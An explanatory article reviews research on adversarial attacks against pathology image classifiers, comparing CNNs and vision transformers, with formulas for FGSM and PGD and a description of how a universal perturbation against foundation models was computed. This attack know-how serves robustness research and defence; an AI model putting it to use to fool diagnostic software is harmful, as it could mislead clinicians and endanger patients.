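# Jakob Nikolas Kather's research on adversarial robustness in computational pathology

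## How AI classifies tissue slides and how small image changes mislead it

Jakob Nikolas Kather is an oncologist and AI researcher in Dresden. His group works in computational pathology, which uses software to analyse digital images of stained tissue, mostly to classify tumours or predict their mutations. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, with Kather as last author, reported that tiny deliberate changes to such images can make a classifier misidentify the type of cancer. They also reported that one kind of neural network resists these changes far better than another.

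### From slide to prediction

A whole-slide image is a digital scan of a complete stained tissue section. It is much too large for a neural network to process at once, so Kather's group cuts each scan into square tiles, 512 pixels on a side. At half a micrometre per pixel, a tile is about a quarter of a millimetre wide. Software discards the tiles that show only background or blur and evens out differences in staining colour. The only label comes from the pathology report and applies to the whole slide. Nobody outlines the tumour by hand, so every tile from a slide of clear cell kidney cancer is used in training as an example of that cancer. For a new patient, the model scores each tile and the software averages the scores.

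Some inherited labels are bound to be wrong because, as *Decoding pathology* points out, the tumour may fill only a small part of the slide, and the other tiles then show no sign of the diagnosis. Averaging over the tiles corrects much of this, since random errors on single tiles tend to cancel, but it doesn't help against an attacker who shifts every tile's prediction in the same direction. Multiple-instance learning instead gives the label to a whole bag of tiles. Newer pipelines, such as the one in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, compute each tile's features with a pathology foundation model (a large model pretrained on many tissue images) and combine them into one prediction per slide.

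The model that scores a tile is usually one of two kinds. One is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides filters only a few pixels wide across the tile. The first filters respond to simple features such as edges. Later layers filter the responses of earlier ones, combining edges into the outlines of cells and cells into larger tissue patterns. ResNet, the most common example, condenses the tile into a list of numbers (2,048 in the version the group attacked), and a final layer turns these into a score for each class.

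A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the tile into a grid of patches. A tile of 224 × 224 pixels yields 49 patches of 32 × 32. The model flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, maps the list to a vector of fixed length and adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through layers of self-attention. In each layer, the model computes how much every patch should count for every other patch and uses these weights to combine information from the patches into an updated vector for each one. Opposite corners of a tile can therefore influence each other from the first layer, whereas a CNN relates them only after many layers have widened the image area it covers. The ViT in the attack study ends with 768 numbers per tile. In either architecture, these internal numbers make up the latent space.

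Studies in this field mostly report performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Ten patients with clear cell cancer and ten with another type form 100 positive-negative pairs, and an AUROC of 0.96 means the classifier ranks 96 of them correctly. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Values well below 0.5 are rare in ordinary use, but an attack can produce them by making the classifier systematically wrong, not just uncertain.

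Kather's group used a comparison it had published a few months earlier to help choose its targets. *Benchmarking weakly-supervised deep learning pipelines for whole slide classification in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Muti and colleagues, 2022) tested six methods on six tasks, with 2,980 patients for training and patients from other institutions for validation. Three methods averaged tile scores and used ResNet, EfficientNet (a CNN that needs less computation) or a ViT. The other three used multiple-instance learning. All six easily told apart the subtypes of kidney cancer, but predicting molecular changes was harder. For microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer, a sign of faulty DNA repair that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy, the ViT reached an AUROC of 0.885 in the validation patients, while the three multiple-instance methods reached between 0.585 and 0.819.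 Over all the molecular tasks, the ViT and EfficientNet each significantly outperformed another method in 7 of 25 comparisons, and ResNet did so in 5. None of the three was significantly outperformed.

The attack study cites this benchmark as its reason for using ResNet and ViT, although the benchmark recommended EfficientNet and ViT for molecular prediction. ResNet was still a sensible target because it was the standard CNN at the time.

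### How an attack works

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, made to cause a wrong output. Let x be the pixel values of a tile, y its correct label and L(x, y) the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction departs from y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image instead, looking for the perturbation δ that solves

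maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The bound ε is the attack strength. It keeps each single change small, but it sets no limit on how many pixel values change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient ∇ₓL states for each pixel value how fast the loss rises when that value rises. FGSM needs only its sign:

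x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative.

The following numbers are hypothetical. A colour tile of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. The average absolute gradient of the logit is 0.01, and the attacker may shift each value by ε = 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting a single value changes the logit by a negligible 0.000015. FGSM, however, shifts every value in the direction that lowers the logit, so the total change is 150,528 × 0.0015 × 0.01, or about 2.26. The logit drops to −0.26 and the probability to 44%, which flips the prediction. If the gradient were a quarter as large, the same attack would lower the logit only to 1.44,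 or 81%, and the prediction would not change.

Random noise of the same strength would do almost no harm because its shifts mostly cancel. If every gradient had the size 0.01, the noise would typically move the logit by about 0.006. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that a well-aimed perturbation changes the output of a linear model by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of each shift, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. Because images have many inputs, shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. An ordinary image file stores each colour in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the image would round away a shift of 0.0015. Only someone who can alter the numbers after the software has loaded the image could make such an attack.

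Real networks are not linear, so the sum above is an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are in fact less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A gradient taken at the original image is thus an unreliable guide a little further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each:

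xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and reached nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become the usual test of robustness.

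Both methods, as described so far, are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters but can send altered images to the model and observe its outputs, or train a surrogate model and attack that with a perturbation that may also work on the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, considered black-box attacks the most realistic threat to medical software and tested the surrogate approach on eye photographs, chest X-rays and patches of lymph node tissue. On the tissue patches, where CNNs looked for breast cancer metastases, an almost invisible perturbation lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.56. When the team randomly shuffled the same perturbation across the pixels, the AUROC stayed at 0.87,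 which is strong evidence that the perturbation's pattern, not its size, caused the drop. The AUROC fell to 0.41 when the surrogate shared the target's architecture, but only to 0.71 when it did not.

The main defence is adversarial training, which shows the model attacked images together with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ:

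min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. The software attacks each batch of images with PGD, updates the model on the result, and repeats. This protects only against the perturbations that the inner maximisation allows, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025) give an example with microscope images of brain tumours in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*. PGD cut the patch accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 from 83% to 10%. Their adversarially trained version scored 66% on clean images and 64% under the same attack.

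### Medical attacks before 2022

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) brought the subject to a medical readership with a warning in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. The team had already attacked three accurate medical image classifiers. In their best-known example, a network rates a photograph of a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, then as malignant with 100% confidence after an invisible change to the image. Most of the article concerns motive. When an algorithm decides whether an insurer pays for an operation or whether a drug trial has met its goal, someone stands to gain from manipulating it. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care, but they argued that existing billing fraud showed the incentives were in place. As a modest safeguard, they proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that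 investigators can detect later tampering.

In 2021, Foote, Asif and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on a pathology classifier in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*. They described the study as, to their knowledge, the first systematic evaluation of its kind, although Bortsova and colleagues had attacked tissue patches a year earlier. Foote's team trained a ResNet-18 to recognise tumour cells in about 2,000 patches of breast tissue, and it reached an AUROC of 0.96. White-box PGD then flipped the prediction on every image, even when no pixel value could change by more than half a step on the usual 256-level scale. The team also computed one perturbation from the training images and added it unchanged to new ones. This made the model misclassify as normal 319 of the 376 tumour patches (84.8%) it had correctly recognised. Such an attack is more troubling in practice because the attacker does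 not need a new calculation for each patient.

The alterations made little difference to a pathologist, who viewed 20 tumour patches in two rounds and recognised 17 and 18 of the originals and 18 of the altered versions both times. This was a small test with a single reader, and the study covered only one CNN on isolated patches. It left open whether averaging over a whole slide would weaken such attacks and whether another architecture would fare better.

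*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) examines why adversarial training, a defence against such attacks, reduces accuracy. The study used X-rays, CT and MRI scans, not tissue. To a first approximation, an FGSM attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, the same product as in the worked example, so adversarial training amounts to shrinking those gradients. If they shrink too much, the model also stops responding to faint details that help with the diagnosis. To recover the lost accuracy, Han and colleagues used dual batch normalization. Batch normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network according to the statistics of the current batch of images. The team gave clean and attacked images separate sets of these layers and let them share all other parameters.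 This closed the accuracy gap to ordinary training on their own test data. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model came close to the standard one but was slightly worse for some findings, such as an enlarged heart.

Kather was not an author of that paper, but three of its authors, Tianyu Han, Volkmar Schulz and Daniel Truhn, co-wrote the 2022 study of adversarial attacks with him. That study tested dual batch normalization on tissue tiles.

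## The 2022 experiments on kidney and stomach cancer slides

Bortsova's and Foote's teams had attacked CNNs on isolated patches of tissue. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked a complete pipeline that produces one prediction per patient, and ran the same attacks on a CNN and a ViT. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in September 2022. The journal identified one of its reviewers as Pin-Yu Chen, who had co-written two earlier technical studies on the robustness of ViTs that the paper cites.

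### Cohorts, models and attacks

The main task was to tell apart three subtypes of kidney cancer: clear cell, papillary and chromophobe. The group trained its models on slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and tested them on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. The second task was to separate intestinal from diffuse stomach cancer. For this, the group trained on 191 patients from the same collection and tested on 249 from Bern, leaving out tumours of mixed or uncertain type. It drew 100 random tiles from each slide and, before training, discarded tiles at random until every class had the same number.

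The group trained its two main models, ResNet-50 and a ViT, five times each with different random seeds and reported the mean AUROC. On unaltered kidney slides, ResNet reached 0.960 and ViT 0.958 (p = 0.98). On stomach slides, they reached 0.782 and 0.768. Because the two models performed about equally well without an attack, their results under attack are easy to compare.

Most of the experiments used PGD, the multi-step gradient attack, at three strengths: ε = 0.25, 0.75 and 1.5 × 10⁻³, here called low, medium and high. The group also tried five other attacks:

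- FGSM, the single-step gradient attack.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square, a black-box attack that places square-shaped changes at random positions.
- AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced as a combination of FAB, Square and two versions of PGD. It counts the worst result for each image.
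- AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. Its strength has a scale of its own (20, 40 and 60).

To find out when a person would notice the noise, the group attacked three tiles from the Aachen slides with PGD at 50 strengths between 0 and 0.5. One doctor, blinded to the strengths, judged whether noise was detectable. A logistic regression put the threshold at ε = 0.19 for noise computed against ResNet and 0.13 for ViT. One observer and three tiles are too few to establish a precise threshold, and elsewhere the paper gives the limit of perception as 0.1. This uncertainty hardly matters for the main experiments, because their high attack strength was about 1/87 of the lower measured threshold.

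### Classification under attack

The table below lists the mean AUROCs for kidney cancer under PGD. The last two rows are for models that the group trained on attacked tiles.

| Model | No attack | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ViT | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| ViT, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

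Without a defence, ResNet's performance fell by 0.531 at the high attack strength, and ViT's fell by 0.131, about a quarter as much. Averaging over tiles did not prevent ResNet's drop.

The authors call ViT significantly more robust at all three strengths and give p-values of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, but the first is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They did not correct for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and only the result at high strength would meet it. The tests compare five training runs of one model with five of the other, all on the same 249 patients, so they indicate whether the gap would recur after retraining but not whether it would recur in patients from another hospital.

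A p-value of 0.01 is also surprisingly high for a gap of 0.4. Given the ViT's standard deviation of 0.032, it implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 among the five ResNets. Some of them must have withstood the attack far better than others, although they had the same architecture and training patients. The average gap at high strength is large, but it doesn't reliably predict how any single ResNet would perform.

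On the stomach cancer slides, ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.380, 0.029 and 0.000 as attack strength increased. ViT did significantly better at each strength (p ≤ 0.01).

An AUROC of 0 means that the classifier ranks every pair the wrong way round, whereas random guessing would give about 0.5. Reversing the classifier's output would therefore give a perfect ranking. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for clinicians, lists values below 0.5 as an error that can arise when the analyst sets the direction of the test wrongly. In the stomach experiment, the direction was right and the attack reversed the ranking. Reversing it again would give an AUROC of 1.000, higher than the model's 0.782 on the clean slides. This is possible because PGD uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the diagnosis.

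The kidney result of 0.429, which is close to chance, may understate how many patients were misclassified. The group used a micro-averaged AUROC, which pools each patient's scores for all the classes. With three subtypes, an attack can raise one wrong subtype above the correct one while the correct one still outranks the other wrong one. A model that misclassified every kidney patient could therefore score about 0.5, whereas with two classes it would score 0. This may explain part of the difference between the kidney and stomach results. The stomach models' original predictions were also weaker, and so probably easier to overturn.

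### Defences

For adversarial training, the group attacked the training tiles with PGD at the high strength. This lowered the AUROC on clean kidney slides by 0.006 for ResNet and by 0.020 for ViT. Under attack, the adversarially trained ResNet performed better than the ViT without adversarial training at every strength, and also better than the adversarially trained ViT. At low attack strength, adversarial training lowered ViT's AUROC from 0.944 to 0.932.

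The stomach cancer results were less one-sided. The trained ResNet scored 0.754 on clean slides and 0.731, 0.679 and 0.595 under low-, medium- and high-strength attacks. The trained ViT scored 0.737 on clean slides and 0.724, 0.699 and 0.657 under attack, slightly behind the ResNet at low strength but ahead at medium and high strength. Both models did a good deal worse than on kidney cancer, although the group tested them with the same attack it had used to train them, at strengths no higher than in training.

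The second defence, dual batch normalization, did not improve on ordinary adversarial training. ResNet reached 0.946 with it on clean kidney slides, not significantly below the original model (p = 0.58), and did no better under PGD than with ordinary adversarial training. The technique is meant to restore accuracy on clean images, but ResNet had lost almost none on the kidney slides. It also requires whoever runs the model to choose between normalization layers for clean and attacked images without knowing which kind an image is. The choice matters because Han and colleagues found that the loss surface of the same network changes dramatically when the layers for clean images replace those for attacked ones.

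### The size of the advantage

In their abstract, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe ViTs as "orders of magnitude more robust" than CNNs, which ought to mean at least a hundred times more robust. Readers can check this claim against the attack success rates. The group ran all six attacks on 450 tiles from the Aachen slides and counted how often the prediction changed. The models tested included BiT (Big Transfer), a CNN similar to ResNet but with more parameters and more pretraining data. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, against models without adversarial training at low, medium and high attack strength. A lower rate means a more robust model.

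| Attack | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.3 / 32.7 / 46.0 | 16.4 / 35.6 / 46.0 | 2.2 / 6.4 / 12.9 |
| PGD | 14.4 / 34.7 / 50.2 | 16.2 / 33.8 / 45.6 | 2.2 / 7.3 / 14.4 |
| Square | 5.8 / 13.6 / 24.0 | 2.2 / 7.6 / 15.8 | 0.6 / 2.0 / 3.1 |
| FAB | 12.7 / 29.8 / 44.4 | 19.8 / 43.6 / 56.4 | 2.0 / 6.0 / 12.0 |
| AutoAttack | 13.6 / 33.1 / 48.7 | 19.8 / 44.4 / 56.9 | 2.0 / 6.4 / 13.3 |
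| AdvDrop | 68.7 / 67.6 / 55.8 | 63.1 / 68.4 / 70.0 | 61.6 / 45.1 / 45.1 |

At low strength, PGD changed ResNet's prediction on 65 tiles and ViT's on 10, a ratio of 6.5. At high strength, it changed 226 and 65 predictions, a ratio of 3.5. Across the five attacks limited by ε, the ratio ranges from 3.5 to 9.6. The highest ratio comes from the Square attack at low strength, which changed ViT's prediction on only about three tiles. For AdvDrop, the ratio never exceeds 1.5.

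ViT's advantage can also be measured by how much stronger an attack must be to do the same damage. PGD changed 14.4% of ResNet's predictions at low strength and 14.4% of ViT's at high strength, which is six times greater. FGSM, FAB and AutoAttack give nearly the same factor. By either measure, ViT's advantage is useful but less than tenfold.

ViT's advantage also disappeared when the attacks were strong enough. At ε = 0.1, the attacks succeeded on 52% to 64% of tiles for all three untrained models, and ResNet did slightly better than ViT under Square, FAB and AutoAttack. The authors considered such attacks of little practical relevance because a person might notice them.

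At ε = 0.1, Square matched AutoAttack's success rate on each model: 54.9% for ResNet, 58.0% for BiT and 55.8% for ViT. It is surprising that attacks this strong failed on almost half the tiles. The most likely explanation is that both attacks skip tiles that the model already misclassifies, so the rates are the share of tiles each model classified correctly before the attack. If so, AutoAttack at high strength would have overturned about 89% of ResNet's correct tile predictions and 24% of ViT's. The ratio between the models would hardly change, but both would be more vulnerable than the published percentages suggest.

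An attacker would not need much time. PGD took 2.5 seconds per tile against ResNet and 4.4 seconds against ViT, or roughly four and seven minutes for a slide's 100 tiles. The black-box Square attack took about half a minute per tile against either model, so a slide would take most of an hour.

The study included BiT to test whether ViT's robustness came from its larger number of parameters or from pretraining on more images, rather than from its architecture. If so, BiT, a larger CNN with more pretraining, should also have been more robust than ResNet. The paper describes BiT as "even more susceptible" than ResNet, but across the 18 comparisons in the table above, BiT did worse in 11, better in 6 and equally well in one. It was clearly less robust than ResNet under FAB and AutoAttack and clearly more robust under Square.

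Results after adversarial training were just as mixed. At high strength, AutoAttack still succeeded on 41.6% of tiles for BiT, against 6.9% for ResNet and 3.8% for ViT. Under AdvDrop and at ε = 0.1, however, BiT was the best of the three. The experiment is evidence against the idea that more parameters and data are enough to make a CNN as robust as a ViT. But BiT was only one model and increased both at once, so the experiment cannot show how much either contributes.

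The adversarially trained ViT had a lower attack success rate than the adversarially trained ResNet in 17 of 23 comparisons. There are 23 because AdvDrop was tested at three strengths and the other five attacks at four. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues write that ViT "outperformed ResNet in 9 out of 24 experiments", but nine is the number in which ViT did best of all three models, including BiT, as the bold type in their table confirms. The error makes their own case look weaker than it is. In the six comparisons that ResNet won, the difference was a single tile, for instance three changed predictions against four. ViT's lead was larger at high attack strength, where PGD changed 17 of its predictions and 30 of ResNet's.

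This seems to conflict with the AUROCs for kidney cancer, where the trained ResNet scored higher at every attack strength. The success rate counts individual tiles whose prediction changed, however small the shift in score, while the AUROC depends on how the averaged scores rank whole patients. The patient-level result matters more to a hospital, and it is based on far more than 450 tiles.

The success rates further qualify the authors' view that the defences "require precise knowledge of the type of attack". Training on PGD alone also protected ResNet against FGSM, FAB, AutoAttack and even Square, which uses no gradients. At high strength, Square's success rate fell from 24.0% to 2.0%. The exception was AdvDrop, whose success rate at its highest setting rose from 55.8% to 75.8% against ResNet and from 45.1% to 64.4% against ViT. A defender therefore seems to need to anticipate the kind of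 change to the image and its approximate strength, but not the particular algorithm. Strength matters because at ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded more often against the adversarially trained ResNet (72.4%) than against the ordinary one (64.0%).

### The recommendation and its limits

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that the large-scale use of AI in pathology "should rely on ViTs rather than CNN-based classifiers". They pointed to two products already on the market, Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal, which predict cancer patients' survival from their slides. They presumed from public information that both used CNNs. In the discussion section, which is more cautious than the abstract, they wrote that ViTs "seem" more robust, that the findings "provide an argument" for using them, and that no model is fully attack-proof.

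The recommendation follows from the data for a developer who would otherwise deploy an undefended CNN. In these two tasks, ViT was about as accurate on clean slides and lost much less accuracy under attack. The case is weaker for a developer willing to use adversarial training, since the adversarially trained ResNet gave the best results under attack on kidney cancer. The authors objected to relying on that defence because it does not work against every type of attack. AdvDrop did get past it, but AdvDrop also changed between 45% and 62% of the undefended ViT's predictions.

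The authors acknowledged that studying only cancer and only classification was a limitation. A pathologist can check a tumour's subtype by looking at the slide, but nobody can check a predicted response to therapy this way, and a wrong prediction would be discovered only later, in the course of the patient's illness. The study also left out one-pixel attacks, which alter a single point of the image, and physical-world attacks, which alter the object itself before a camera or scanner records it. The authors expected that models combining text and images could make new types of attack possible.

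## Whether vision transformers are robust in themselves

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues described ViTs as "inherently robust" and recommended them on that basis. The recommendation depends on the robustness coming from the architecture itself. If it came from the ViT's training, or held only against very weak attacks, a hospital that replaced a CNN with a ViT might gain little.

### The proposed mechanism

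To find out why the ViT did better, the group compared the two models' gradients. The ViT's were consistently smaller, so the same change in the pixels affects its output less. The noise used against the ViT lined up with the borders between patches, while the noise used against ResNet had no clear spatial order. The group inferred that a ViT learns less about lines and edges because it works on whole patches, and therefore reacts less to fine-grained noise.

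The group then examined the latent space, using principal component analysis to reduce the features of each of the 150 highest-scoring tiles to two numbers. On clean tiles, the cancer subtypes formed tighter clusters in the ViT than in ResNet, with centres further apart. The attack scattered ResNet's clusters more than the ViT's. The group also used Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most influence a prediction. ResNet tended to rely on one region of a clean tile, and under attack the marked area spread into parts that were probably irrelevant. The ViT relied on several regions, which did not visibly change under attack.

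All of this describes how two trained models differ. It doesn't show that the architecture is the cause, because the group never changed one component, such as self-attention, while holding everything else fixed. The group writes that robustness "is associated with" these properties, although the paper's section is headed "Mechanism".

The small gradients do little to explain the result, since any network that resists weak attacks will tend to have them, whatever the reason. Adversarial training produces them in CNNs too. The stability of the clusters and importance maps may also be a sign of robustness rather than its source. The final layer computes its prediction from the latent features, so an attack that fails to change the prediction has probably not moved the features far either.

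The tighter clusters on clean tiles are better evidence, since they exist before any attack. But the two models classified clean slides equally well, and distances in their latent spaces are hard to compare because each network has its own scale. The group rescaled the plotted components to run from 0 to 1, which makes the distances depend on the outermost tiles.

The group's data allow a partial test of the idea that ViTs rely less on fine detail. AdvDrop, which removes fine detail, changed about half of the ViT's predictions, so the ViT clearly needed much of that detail. The idea may still be partly right, because ResNet did worse at every setting.

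### Matched training

The ViT had more parameters than the ResNet and was pretrained on more images. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, had already criticised earlier studies for such unequal comparisons. They chose two models of similar size: ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a small ViT with about 22 million. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and the models reached almost the same accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%).

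Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, ResNet's accuracy fell to 17.8% and DeiT's to 22.1%, so the attack overturned about 77% of ResNet's correct predictions and 71% of DeiT's. In the 2022 study, AutoAttack succeeded between three and seven times as often against ResNet as against the ViT. The two results are not directly comparable because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a prediction is easier to change when there are more wrong answers nearby. The ratio between the models' attack success rates also shrinks when an attack succeeds on most images. Still, when the models were matched in size and training data, the transformer's lead was small, and at ε = 4/255 both scored 0%.

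Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially at 4/255. DeiT was initially more accurate under PGD, at 40.3% against ResNet's 32.3%. ResNet normally uses an activation function called ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. Transformers use a smooth alternative, GELU, which gives adversarial training better gradients. When the team replaced ReLU with GELU in ResNet, its accuracy rose to 40.3% too. The two models also tied under AutoAttack, at 35.5%, so self-attention gave DeiT no measurable advantage in this comparison.

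Training also explained another apparent advantage of transformers. In an attack that pastes four small textured patches onto the image, DeiT kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet only 19.7%. But DeiT's training had included CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another and so resembles the attack. When ResNet was trained with CutMix too, its accuracy under the attack rose to 49.1%.

The BiT control in the 2022 study does not address these factors, and it may not have tested the effect of model size either. The paper equates BiT with "ResNet50-v2". *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) lists the standard BiT of that depth with 25 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-50, though wider versions have far more. If Kather's group used the standard version, its control varied the pretraining but hardly the size.

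Pinto and colleagues also show why BiT is a weak representative of CNNs. They studied unusual photographs and drawings, not adversarial attacks, and pretrained all models on the same dataset but used each family's own training recipe. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the standard BiT reached 11% accuracy and ViT-B/16 reached 24%. ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN about as large as that ViT, reached 53%. ConvNeXt borrows many design choices from transformers but has no self-attention. Larger ViTs did much better than ViT-B/16, and Pinto and colleagues found "no clear winner" across all their tests. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also reports that CNNs with a few borrowed design elements can match or outperform transformers on unusual images.

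Another of their experiments is relevant to the importance maps. They joined a handwritten digit to a more complex photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class. When they replaced the photographs at random, ViT-B/16 still scored 99.8%. When they replaced the digits, its score fell to 48.6%, about chance. The CNNs behaved the same way. A model with self-attention can therefore use information from the whole image but doesn't necessarily do so.

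The two teams disagree about unusual images. Bai's team found that DeiT beat ResNet on them even after the team had tuned ResNet's training, and credited self-attention. Pinto's team objected that Bai's had compared DeiT only with an old CNN and had weakened DeiT by shortening its usual training. The second objection also applies to the tie under adversarial attack, where a fully trained DeiT might have done better than ResNet. Neither team used tissue images, so the tie may not hold in pathology. It still makes training a serious alternative explanation for the 2022 result, and the 2022 study did not rule that explanation out.

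### The gap in attack strength

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured attack success at strengths up to ε = 0.0015 and then at 0.1, which is 67 times stronger. At 0.1, both ResNet and the ViT failed on more than half the tiles, even after adversarial training. The two strengths that robustness researchers use most often, 4/255 (0.016) and 8/255 (0.031), fall between these values, so the study does not show how much of the ViT's advantage would remain at those strengths.

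A rough extrapolation suggests that little of the ViT's robustness would remain at 4/255 (about 0.016). PGD changed half of ResNet's predictions at a strength of 0.0015. If it again needed six times the strength against the ViT, as it did for lower success rates, it would change half of the ViT's predictions at 0.009. This estimate fits Bai's results, in which both undefended models failed completely at 4/255.

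The low strengths also raise a practical problem. The visibility test suggests that ε refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, because the doctor began to notice noise at 0.13 to 0.19, or 33 to 48 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 0.19 would be invisible. Assuming the scale from 0 to 1, the calculation is simple:

0.0015 × 255 = 0.38 grey levels

Saving an attacked tile as an ordinary 8-bit image would round away such a shift and restore the original exactly, even at the "high" setting. If the software had first stretched the pixel values over a wider range, as is common, the shift would be even smaller.

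An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers in memory, and anyone who could do that could probably change the reported diagnosis directly. The difficulty is greatest for Square, the black-box attack, because a service that accepts ordinary image files would receive the unaltered tile.

The measurements still show that, close to the original image, the ViT's output changes less steeply than the ResNet's. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on slides that a hospital stores or sends to a laboratory.

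### Later attacks on pathology models

Most pathology foundation models are now ViTs, the architecture that Kather's group recommended. Two later studies attacked such models with perturbations large enough to survive rounding. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, altered a single patch of each slide. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, added one fixed noise pattern to every tile.

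The table compares the attack strengths, assuming a scale from 0 to 1 for the 2022 study.

| Study | ε | Grey levels | What the attack alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, low to high | 0.00025–0.0015 | 0.06–0.38 | Each tile separately |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 and 0.016 | 0.26 and 4 | Each photograph separately |
| Liu and colleagues, main experiment | 0.016 | 4 | One patch per slide |
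| Malik and colleagues | 0.016 and 0.031 | 4 and 8 | Each patch separately |
| Wang and colleagues, main experiment | 0.078 | 20 | Every tile, with the same pattern |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, highest | 0.1 | 25.5 | Each tile separately |

Wang's attack is thus about 52 times as strong as the "high" setting of 2022, and its results do not contradict the earlier ones. Also, even at the same ε, a pattern that has to work on every image will usually do less damage than one computed for a particular image.

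Wang and colleagues call their pattern a universal and transferable adversarial perturbation (UTAP). They computed it in about 13 minutes from 900 tiles of colorectal tissue from a public collection that Kather co-published in 2018. They ran each tile through UNI2-h, a ViT foundation model, with and without the pattern, and used a form of PGD to make the two sets of features as dissimilar as possible. This requires no diagnoses. To keep the pattern from fitting UNI2-h too closely, they hid a random half of the pattern at each step and blocked the gradients that pass through self-attention.

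They then tested the pattern on new tiles, using a simple classifier to sort the tiles into nine tissue types from each model's features. With UNI2-h, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% that guessing would give with classes of equal size. Six other ViT foundation models, which were not used to compute the pattern, also lost accuracy. Virchow2 fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect. On tumour images from a different collection, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points across the seven models.

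The pattern also worked on two CNNs. On the same tumour images, KimiaNet fell from 87.2% to 57.5% and CSCO from 51.0% to 11.6%. These losses, of 30 and 39 points, are within the range for the ViTs. The models differed in their pretraining and Wang's team had computed the pattern on a ViT, so this was not a fair comparison of architectures. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that ViTs are inherently protected, at least against a pattern of this strength.

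The UTAP pattern often contains a visible grid that matches the ViT's patches. Ghaffari Laleh's team had seen similar alignment in its noise and connected it with the ViT's robustness, whereas Wang's team regards the patch borders as a weakness that the attack exploits. The pattern also contains dark spots that resemble cell nuclei. Every pathology model has to rely on nuclei, so these spots may be why the attack also works on CNNs, which have no patch grid.

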